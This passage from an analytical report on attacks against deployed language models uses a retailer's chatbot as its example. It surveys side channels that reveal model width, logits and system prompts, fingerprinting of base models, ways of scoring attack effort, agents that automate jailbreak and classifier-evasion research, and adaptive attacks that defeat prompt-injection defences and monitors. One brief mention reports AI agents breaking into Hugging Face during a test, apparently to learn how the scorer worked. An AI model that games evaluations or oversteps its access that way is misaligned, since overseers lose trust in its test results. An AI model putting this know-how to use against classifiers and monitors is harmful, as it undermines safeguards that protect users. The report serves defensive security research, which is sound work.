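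This method can be used to answer yes-or-no questions about a design, but not to find sizes. Gu and colleagues failed to read strangers' prompts one token at a time because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra token in the cache. Repeating a measurement didn't help, since the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess into the cache. At least five providers made changes after the warning.

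### Hardware and rounding

An attacker whose program runs on the same machine as the model can learn more than a remote customer can. Programs that share a processor delay each other, and the pattern of delays depends on what the other program is calculating. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Wei and colleagues that recovered the sizes of all of a model's hidden layers from a program on the same server. This matters to the retailer if it rents space on shared machines, but someone who can only chat with its assistant doesn't have this access.

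Remote customers can also see small numerical differences. When Gu and colleagues sent OpenAI's embedding model the same text repeatedly, the unusually fast replies often differed from the normal ones by between 0.00001 and 0.0001 in each number. They suspect the cache stores its results at lower precision. Some slow replies differed in another way, perhaps because they came from a different type of processor.

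Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding to recover information about the logits' absolute values, which probabilities don't contain. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Carlini and colleagues' attack can find only the differences between logits. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two.

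Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one model, and 29.875 and 27.875 in another. Both models give the tokens the same probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second's. In the first model, the sums are 32 and very slightly more than 32, and the computer rounds the larger sum down to 32, so the tokens tie. In the second model, both sums are just under 32, where the representable numbers are closer together, so the computer keeps the small excess and the second token wins.

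With a series of such tests, Chen and Gong's method recovers the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 queries, without seeing any probabilities. A version that also searches for the right range of values worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running language models. The method requires a service that accepts logit bias, always picks the highest-scoring token, and computes the same scores every time. The experiments used small open models. The extra number has little obvious use to an attacker except in extracting the last layer more completely.

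### Recognising the model behind an application

An outsider can find out which open model the retailer started from by comparing the assistant's answers with those of known models, without measuring the model's width. Asking the assistant for its name is unreliable, because a system prompt can supply a false one and many models get it wrong anyway. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that the open model SOLAR called itself GPT-3, probably because its developers had trained it on text from OpenAI's models.

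A model's answers can help to identify it even when they are wrong, as long as it gives them consistently. LLMmap asks eight questions, chosen because different models answer them differently while each model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt. Some are about the model's maker or training. Others are harmful requests, which models refuse in characteristic words, or sentences that mix several languages. A small neural network then compares the answers with those from known models.

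Pasquini and colleagues tested this on simulated applications with varied system prompts and settings, none of which had been used to train the network. It identified the right model from 42 candidates 95% of the time, and about 90% of the time after only three questions. When they left a model out of the network's training and only added a sample of its answers to the database, accuracy was 81%.

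The retailer's assistant is harder to identify because fine-tuning has changed its answers. LLMmap did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with a fine-tuned version of the same model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to try to trace 22 models to the ones they came from. The first guess was right for five, and the first three guesses included the right answer for eleven. That accuracy is poor, but it may be enough for an attacker willing to try a jailbreak for each of several candidates.

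If a service returns enough logprobs, an outsider can almost certainly identify the model behind it. Each model's outputs fill their own small region of the space of possible outputs, and Finlayson and colleagues could distinguish even successive saved copies of one model in training. They point out that customers can use this to catch unannounced changes. If the outputs change but stay within the same region, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

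### Recovering the system prompt

Many attempts to recover a system prompt rely on getting the model to repeat it. As Kaneko and Baldwin showed, this takes far fewer attempts when the service returns more than just the answer. Logprobs also allow a different method, because a hidden prompt affects the probability of every possible next token, including those the model doesn't choose. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers can reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities.

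This used to require the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. But in the toy model, any two of the first three logits determine the other three, and in larger models, too, some of the logits determine the rest. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) therefore collects the logprobs of only as many tokens as the model is wide, at each step of the answer. For a model of width 4,096 with 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this kind of shortcut reduces the queries needed for one full output from 20,000 to 800. The attacker first has to map the model's outputs, but only once, and can share the result.

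An outsider who sees only the retailer's replies can't use this method, and has to piece the prompt together from what they repeat.

### Disclosure by people and by accident

People who know a design can pass it on. Carlini and colleagues note in their paper that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Yet OpenAI confirmed to them that they had the right widths for two gpt-3.5 models. Thirteen of the paper's fourteen authors worked outside OpenAI, nine of them at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the two widths, so the paper omits them, and keeping them secret now depends on the researchers' discretion.

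Providers also publish facts that outsiders would otherwise have to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI both documented that their chat models used a cache shared within each customer organisation, and Gu and colleagues' timings agreed. Some disclosures are probably oversights. More than half of the APIs in that audit reported the server's processing time with each reply, often in undocumented fields. Using this time removes random internet delays from the measurement. For GPT-4o mini, it raised Gu and colleagues' average precision in recognising cached prompts from 0.79 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

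A stolen or accidentally published copy of the source code would reveal more than any of these measurements. It would show the exact number of layers, the exact routing rules and perhaps the exact monitoring thresholds, and the owner might not know that anyone had read it.

### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Providers can close most of these channels, but usually by removing a feature customers use. Logit bias is the clearest example. Developers use it to keep answers in a fixed format or block unwanted words, and *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses it to adapt models whose weights the user can't change.

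| Change | What it protects | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | The width and last layer, from the cheap attacks | Control over which words the model favours |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | The same | The ability to favour a word |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | The same, by making attacks about ten times as expensive | Uses that need both |
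| Add random noise to the scores | The same, if there is enough noise | Accurate scores |
| Give each user a separate cache | Other users' prompts | A little speed |
| Delay replies that use the cache | Clues about the architecture | The faster replies |
| Block or alter identifying answers | The model's name | Some ordinary answers and refusals |

Blocking identifying answers has the weakest effect. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a defender who replaced any answer that named a model or contained a standard refusal. LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered almost completely when they switched to other kinds of question. A provider can't refuse everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence, and these also identified models if the attacker sent more of them.

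A few defences barely affect users. Chen and Gong's attack stopped working when the software subtracted the highest logit from all the others before it added the bias. Carlini and colleagues suggest disguising the width by adding spare columns to $W$ and feeding them random noise too weak to affect the answers. In their demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. Attackers who learn to recognise the padding can still find the true width.

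Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep the channel open. They argue that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor copy it or improve their own, and that customers benefit from being able to check which model they are paying for. The argument is strongest for width and weaker for the name of an open base model, because an attacker who learns that name knows which surrogate to use.

### How long designs have stayed hidden

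OpenAI had offered ada and babbage since 2020, and their exact widths became public in March 2024. Outsiders have inferred details of later models sooner. OpenAI released text-embedding-3-small in January 2024, and by early October Gu and colleagues had evidence that it was a decoder. Finlayson and colleagues measured the January 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February, within a month of its release, though OpenAI has not confirmed their estimate.

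Each of these facts fits in a word or a number. None of the remote attacks described here recovered the weights of a commercial model's inner layers or its training text. The name of the retailer's base model is also a short fact, and an outsider can start narrowing it down on the first day with eight questions.

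## Know-how: the skill an attack requires

Suppose two people learn which open-weight model the retailer's assistant is based on. One has never attacked a model, and the other does it for a living. Both can download the model and attack programs that researchers have published. The novice will probably run a program with its default settings and give up when the assistant refuses, while the expert will try to find out why it refused.

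### What the expert does differently

An attacker has to decide what the program should search for. Many jailbreak programs search only for a prompt that makes the model begin by agreeing, but the assistant may still go on to refuse. A novice sees only that the attack failed, whereas an expert recognizes that the search met its objective and that the objective needs to change. The objective also has to cover the two classifiers, since a prompt that the assistant would obey is useless if the input classifier blocks it.

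Failed attacks are hard to diagnose because an attacker with only customer access sees the same refusal whatever the cause. The attacker's copy of the base model may be too unlike the assistant, a classifier may have blocked the attack, the gradient may be useless, or the attack code may contain a bug. An expert separates these causes with small tests, starting by running the attack on their own copy. If it fails there too, poor transfer can't be the only problem. If an attack without gradients then does better than one with them, the expert suspects gradient masking.

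Even researchers often get this diagnosis wrong. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They name masked gradients as one of the most common reasons for mistaken claims of robustness. The researchers who made those claims knew everything about their own defences, so lack of knowledge can't explain the mistakes.

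Attackers also need skill in combining steps. If an attacker has a separate trick for each of the retailer's three models, and each trick works half the time independently of the others, all three work together only one time in eight. The tricks can also interfere with each other. A string of odd tokens that defeats the assistant may be what the input classifier was trained to catch, while a disguise that gets past the classifier may leave the assistant unable to understand the request. An expert designs the parts together and tests again after each addition.

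### Rating the effort an attack takes

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smartcards and operating systems, has a standard way to rate how demanding an attack is. Evaluators at security laboratories give the attack points for five factors and add them up. The scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls the total the "attack potential" that an attacker needs.

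| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several different fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
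| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

These are the 2022 values. ISO publishes the same method under the number ISO/IEC 18045, and ISO (2026) lists a new edition from May 2026. Evaluations under that edition should use its table.

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise corresponds to know-how. A proficient person is familiar with how such products behave, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks. Knowledge of the target depends on how closely the developer guards the information. Information is restricted if the developer shares it with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement, sensitive if only certain teams have it, and critical if only a few individuals do. The window of opportunity is a form of attacker access, measured by how long the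 attacker needs it and how many copies of the product the attacker uses up.

A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with "Basic" potential can succeed. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A higher total means a harder attack. A product that claims the highest level of resistance fails if even one attack scoring 24 or less succeeds.

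The methodology includes a worked example in which an attacker guesses a four-digit pass number. No digit may repeat, which leaves $10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 = 5{,}040$ numbers, and the system also bans 14 simple sequences such as 3456. The attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which take about 42 hours because a lock that engages after repeated failures limits him to 60 an hour. The methodology gives this attack 1 point, for a layman with standard equipment, no inside knowledge and "easy" access. Under its own table, the total should be 2, with one point for the time and one for the access. Since "easy" means less than a day of access, 42 hours should strictly count as "moderate", which raises the total to 5. All three totals fall in the lowest band, but evaluators could easily disagree by more in a complicated case.

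### Two attacks on the retailer

Both attackers want the assistant to write something the retailer forbids. The novice downloads a jailbreak program, spends most of three days getting it to run, and tries the results in the customer chat. The expert has obtained leaked documents, meant for only one team at the retailer, that describe the two classifiers and the rule for suspending accounts. He spends three weeks on his own machines building an attack, then sends the assistant a handful of messages. Both cases are invented, and the points given to them are a judgement.

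| Factor | Novice with a public tool | Points | Expert with leaked documents | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three days | 1 | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | Sensitive | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Specialised, including his own attack programs | 4 |
| **Total** | Basic | **2** | High | **22** |

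If the novice's attack works, the retailer's rating is Basic, regardless of the expert's 22 points. If it fails, the retailer can say that the lowest-scoring known attack requires an expert, three weeks and leaked documents. That rating may not last if the documents appear on a public website, because the knowledge they contain would count as public and the same attack would score 15. If the expert then publishes his finished program, another novice may be able to repeat the attack with a score of 2.

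### Where the method fits AI badly

The gap between 22 and 2 comes from treating finding an attack and repeating it as one job. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, scores the two separately when it rates a class of devices called security boxes, although it adds them for the final score. According to slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, smartcard evaluators also give up to 7 points for the expertise needed to find an attack and up to 6 for the expertise needed to repeat it. A jailbreak can be an extreme case, because repeating it may only take copying and pasting text. GlobalPlatform also describes the scaling of attacks as catastrophic and notes that existing methods hardly consider attacks in several parts.

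The window of opportunity is also hard to apply to chatbots. Evaluators count days of access and copies of a device, but someone attacking a chatbot is limited by the number of queries and by how many failed attempts a monitor allows. Evaluators would rate access as "easy" whether the attacker sent three messages or a thousand in an afternoon, though the retailer running the chatbot is far more likely to notice the thousand.

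Evaluators also classify each attack as a success or a failure. A jailbreak may work on 5% of requests, or on one in twenty attempts at the same request, but the table has no row for success rate. The methodology's basic model excludes reliance on unlikely chance, though evaluators may cite such reliance to justify a different rating. According to the methodology, the point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

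A certificate applies to a fixed product, but the retailer can rewrite its system prompt in an hour. The ISO working group responsible for the standard says in its *Liaison Statement* (2026) that it is studying whether AI and cloud systems fit the idea of a "target of evaluation", which assumes a product installed on the customer's premises. The group is also drafting ISO/IEC 25959, an attack-potential table for deep-learning image recognition in uses such as face recognition and autonomous driving. It was still a working draft in March 2026, and language models are not its main subject.

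It may not be possible to express the attacker's effort as a single total. In a case study on autonomous vehicles, *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the risk of attacks on machine learning, produced four measures of that effort. They have to be read separately because no single value could represent them.

### RAND's categories of attacker

Developers who want to protect model weights from theft often start by asking what an attacker could do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of "operational capacity". Each level describes the most capable operation it includes.

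| Level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

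The report describes 38 ways to steal weights, estimates how feasible each would be for attackers at each level, and proposes five matching levels of security. The scale helps a laboratory decide whether to defend itself against criminals or foreign intelligence services. It is less useful to the retailer, whose base model is free to download. OC1 ranges from complete novices to people broadly capable in information security, so it groups together people whose chances of jailbreaking the assistant could be very different.

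RAND extended the framework in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which keeps five levels of attacker but considers the theft of techniques and design know-how. It identifies 44 ways to steal these and proposes five new security levels. Weights are files, which a company can keep in a few places, but an insight may also be in source code, messages and people's heads, and a spy may need only a short conversation to get it. The main recommendation is to divide insights among staff so that few people hold a complete one. This know-how is skill at building AI systems, but it can also help an attacker, since someone who has trained a classifier has a good idea of what it will miss.

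### Whether AI systems can supply the skill

All these ratings assume that expertise is scarce. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and act on the results, could do all of the expert's work in a day. A layman with the leaked documents would then score 0 for time, 0 for expertise, 7 for knowledge, 1 for access and 0 for equipment. The total would fall from 22 to 8, which is in the lowest band, and 7 of those 8 points would come from the secrecy of the documents.

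*AutoAdvExBench* tests how close agents are to this on one kind of expert work, breaking defences for image classifiers. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and got 51 implementations of published defences working. They added 24 from a self-study course, which are real defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to change the images within a set limit so that the classifier mislabels them. A defence counts as broken when its accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack.

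General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works through the stages a human expert would follow. It gets the defence running, makes it possible to calculate a gradient, takes one step along the gradient to check that the direction is useful, and then takes many more. The table shows, for each of two models, the number of the 51 published defences on which it completed each stage.

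| Stage completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Defence runs correctly | 15 | 31 |
| Gradient available | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack works | 8 | 13 |
| Many-step attack works | 6 | 11 |

Most failures came early and had little to do with the theory of attacks. Research code is messy, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Later failures were closer to the diagnosis problem. When a defence masked its gradients, an agent could take steps that made no progress and never find the right fix.

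Extra knowledge did little to help the agents. Giving them the paper that described a defence didn't improve their results and sometimes made them worse. Even a published paper explaining how to attack the defence made no significant difference. The agents were much like the novice who knows the base model's name but not how to use it.

The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and for a combination of several agents.

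| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The papers report 13%, although 6 of 51 is nearer 12%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 look almost equal on the exercises, yet Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Tests built from exercises can therefore both overstate what an agent can do and hide progress. The scores date from July 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores are better evidence of where agents used to get stuck than of what they can do now.

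### Agents that design attacks

By 2026, agents could improve on the attack programs themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received the working code and results of 33 published attack algorithms, along with a program that scored new ones. An agent proposed an algorithm, wrote it, tested it, read the score and tried again. Most of the experiment used Claude Opus 4.6. All the algorithms were meant for a white-box attacker, though some of the published ones didn't use gradients.

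One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that judges whether a message is safe and could serve as the retailer's input classifier. The agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful request, and the experimenters tested the algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm got 48% of these past the classifier, while the agents' best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it.

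Another target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, had been trained to resist prompt injection. The agents developed algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models, where the task was only to make the models output random strings of tokens. The best of these algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while the best published algorithm succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. Success meant making the model output one harmless word, which is easier than getting a long and useful answer to a forbidden question.

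Most of the gains came from combining parts of older algorithms and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare. The agents did much worse without the library of published attacks. On one test model, Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12 with the library but only to 2.12 when it started from a single algorithm and had to look for others online. In *AutoAdvExBench*, by contrast, attack papers had hardly helped the agents. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but these agents also had attacks in the form of working code and received a clear score for every attempt.

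The experimenters had also done some of the expert's work by choosing the objective, including the exact output that each attack should force. The agents only had to find better ways of reaching it. In the retailer's case, somebody would still have to decide what to aim for and how to get past three models at once with few failed attempts. The experiment shows that AI can improve an attack once the problem is clearly defined. It is weaker evidence that AI can supply the other skills, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still recommends using human attackers alongside automated ones to test language-model defences.

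Evidence about general security skill supports the same conclusion. In a comparison of what AI developers disclose, VentureBeat credits Anthropic with reporting more than 500 previously unknown software flaws found by its model and naming the affected projects. The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how much help the model had. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked.

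### Automation for defenders

A developer can run the same agents on its own system before release. It has the weights, the classifiers and the thresholds, and no monitor will suspend its account, so it should get more out of each run than an outsider. The runs need not be expensive. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. *Claudini*'s algorithms are public, and the paper argues that automated attack research should be the minimum test for any new defence.

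*AutoDojo* (2026) shows what defenders can learn this way. It automatically tests defences against prompt injection in agents that use tools, for example to send messages or pay bills, and adapts its attacks to each defence. Five of the ten defences it tested had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Adaptive attacks got through all of those five except Progent. A company that had relied on the fixed test could have chosen one of the four that failed.

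Automation also helps defenders find ordinary software flaws, which maintainers can fix with an update. The benefit is less certain for a weakness in a model's weights. Meta-SecAlign-70B had already been trained to resist prompt injection when the new algorithms beat it, and more training might only move the weakness elsewhere. A retailer that finds such a weakness before an attacker does can still choose another model, or stop the assistant from taking any action that a successful prompt injection could exploit.

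## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Four of the defences in *AutoDojo* stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set, then failed against attacks designed for them. This happens often, because researchers tune their attacks on existing systems, and the attacks come to depend on features of those systems, such as a usable gradient or an output that doesn't change when the same input is repeated. A new defence can block these attacks by removing one of those features, even if every input that would fool the model still exists. Suppose the retailer trains its input classifier on 5,000 jailbreaks from the internet and tests it on another 500 from the same collection. A high score shows that the classifier recognises jailbreaks of that kind, but it is only weak evidence that the classifier would stop an attacker who knows what it was trained on and writes something different.

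Even a large number of random tests can miss a rare failure that an attacker would deliberately look for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

### Weaknesses that exist and weaknesses an attacker finds

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this in terms of two quantities. The true adversarial risk is the model's average loss when every input is replaced by the worst one nearby:

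$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, $N_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of images within the allowed distance of it, $m_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss. A test measures something else, the average loss on the images that one particular attack $f$ produces. If $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ is that measured loss, then

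$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

The attack can at best find the image in the set with the highest loss, so the measured loss never exceeds the true worst-case loss. Such tests can therefore err only by making a defence look better than it is.

Suppose that for 900 of 1,000 photographs, some allowed change fools the classifier, but an attack finds such a change for only 250 of them. The measured accuracy is 75% when the true figure is 10%, so the obscurity, in terms of accuracy, is 65 percentage points. Against a better attacker, who finds a change for 850 of the 900, the same classifier has an obscurity of only 5 points. Obscurity therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and an attacker who learns how the defence works can reduce it without changing the model.

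Nobody can calculate the true risk of a large network, because that would mean checking every allowed image. But if a stronger attack finds more weak inputs than a weaker one, the weaker attack must have missed at least the difference. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking, before running any test, whether it would find weak inputs if they existed. One common test fails this check because it uses images prepared on the undefended classifier to test the defended one, which may have different weaknesses. They found a model that lost almost no accuracy in such a test, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

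### Defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand a white-box attacker, though none came with a proof. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

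One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small increase to 0.67 doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero, although an increase to 0.71 would change the seventh digit to a one. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they classified the image, but calculated the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly with the pixel value. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

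The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on attacked images. They reported 80% accuracy under attack, which the new attack cut to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the model weaker. The designers' own results had included a warning sign. Their attack with full access to the defended model reduced accuracy only to 80%, while images prepared on a different model reduced it to 67%, even though an attacker with more knowledge should never do worse.

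Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They used the model's outputs, rather than its gradient, to estimate a useful direction for changing the input, much as a query-based attacker does. The table shows how often the defended classifiers were right under attack.

| Defence | Earlier attacks | Uesato and colleagues | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which rebuilds the image before classifying it | 75% | below 10% | 9% |
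| Random resizing and padding | 36% | below 1% | 0% |
| Input transformations without a usable gradient | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) | 47% | below 47% | 47% |

The two teams allowed different amounts of change to some of the images, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. Still, the same defences failed against both teams' methods, which were unrelated. The one defence that held up used a model trained on attacks that were optimised afresh against it throughout training, and even that model got more than half of the attacked images wrong.

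### Why averaging defeats randomness

Some of the seven defences changed something at random each time they classified an image. Xie and colleagues, for instance, rescaled each image from 299 pixels wide to a random size between 299 and 330, then placed it at random inside a frame 331 pixels wide. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attacker who knows the procedure still doesn't know which combination will come up, and a change to the image that fools the classifier under one combination may fail under another.

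Xie and colleagues tested their defence with an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% of the images correctly classified. They thought an attack on many more would be computationally impossible. But the attacker doesn't have to work through the combinations. He wants an image that fools the classifier on average over the random transformation $t$, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

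$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

At every step, the attacker draws a few new transformations, calculates the gradient under each, and moves in the direction of their mean. Suppose one pixel's entry in the gradient averages 0.1 over all the transformations, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the values follow a bell curve, a single draw has the right sign only about 58% of the time. The mean of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.05, so it has the right sign about 98% of the time. As in an opinion poll, the precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so adding more combinations of transformations doesn't make the attack much harder.

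Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, counting an image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. The earlier attack had failed because its images overfitted to the few combinations it used. Another random defence switches off some of the network's units. Its designers had tested it with a single step along a single gradient, but averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat it.

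Randomness makes the attacker do more computation. It may also protect a model whose gradients point in unrelated directions from one random draw to the next, but such a model would have trouble classifying the same image consistently.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of a hidden gradient:

- One large step does better than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
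- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds weak inputs that the gradient attack misses.
- A looser limit doesn't help the attacker.

They warned that the list might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to use it as a fixed test, treating a defence with none of the five signs as genuine. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the list isn't enough to establish whether a defence that injects random noise into the network is genuine.

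### Twelve defences for language models

Most researchers who proposed defences for language models tested them against fixed collections of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that they had not adapted to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve of these defences with methods adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

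| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | 3 | 95% or more |
| Trains the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% or more |
| Screens text with a separate classifier | 4 | 90% or more against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% against one; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task against the other |

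They considered three levels of access. With the most access, the attacker has the weights and can calculate gradients. With less, the attacker sees the scores behind each output, and with the least, only the output itself. They also used four kinds of attacker: a gradient method, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites its own best attempts, and people. More than 500 people took part in a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. They used the gradient method on only one defence, because such methods are still unreliable for text.

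The table compares a fixed attack with the evolutionary search in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent uses tools and reads text that an attacker may have planted. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, and PIGuard is a screening classifier.

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
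| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defence, so using it to test a defence on that model would have given a perfect result whether or not the defence worked. PIGuard did make the search succeed less often, but it also almost halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

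Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompts add no protection. Their Gemini results are consistent with this, but the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini was 47% with Spotlighting and 75% without it. Part of that difference could be chance, because the attack search's results vary a good deal from run to run. They believe a larger attack budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance, which is plausible, but they did not show it.

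The test of MELON, one of the twelve defences, directly measures how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the planted text must have caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. Without this information, the search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, because some of its texts happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers gave it the paper and the code, it learned to write text that had a different effect when the agent was summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%. The knowledge helped, but most of the success came from trial and error.

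### How far the twelve failures generalise

The twelve results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test, and those tests differed. The results also don't measure the resources an attack requires. The trained attacker was built on a closed language model with no safety training, which few outsiders could obtain. Its input included the methods section of each defence's paper, and it had 32 sessions of five attempts at every target.

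The search used much less computation. It was allowed 800 queries per target, and successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Heavy computation therefore can't explain most of the defences' failures. But when the search attacked the screening classifiers, it also received their confidence scores, which the retailer's customers would not see. No monitor suspended it for failed attempts.

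They mainly tested the defences one at a time, while the retailer's assistant sits between two classifiers. Some results cover two defences together. With PIGuard in front of Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model that *Claudini*'s algorithms beat, attacks succeeded 64% of the time, which is lower than the 96% for the model alone but still far from safe.

The twelve failures are strong evidence against four popular approaches as they stood in 2025, but they aren't evidence that every defence must fail. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an attack on such a design would certainly have failed, because planted text can't alter an existing plan. These designs suit fewer tasks, since an agent often needs to read a message to know what to do next. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks also failed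 to get past Progent.

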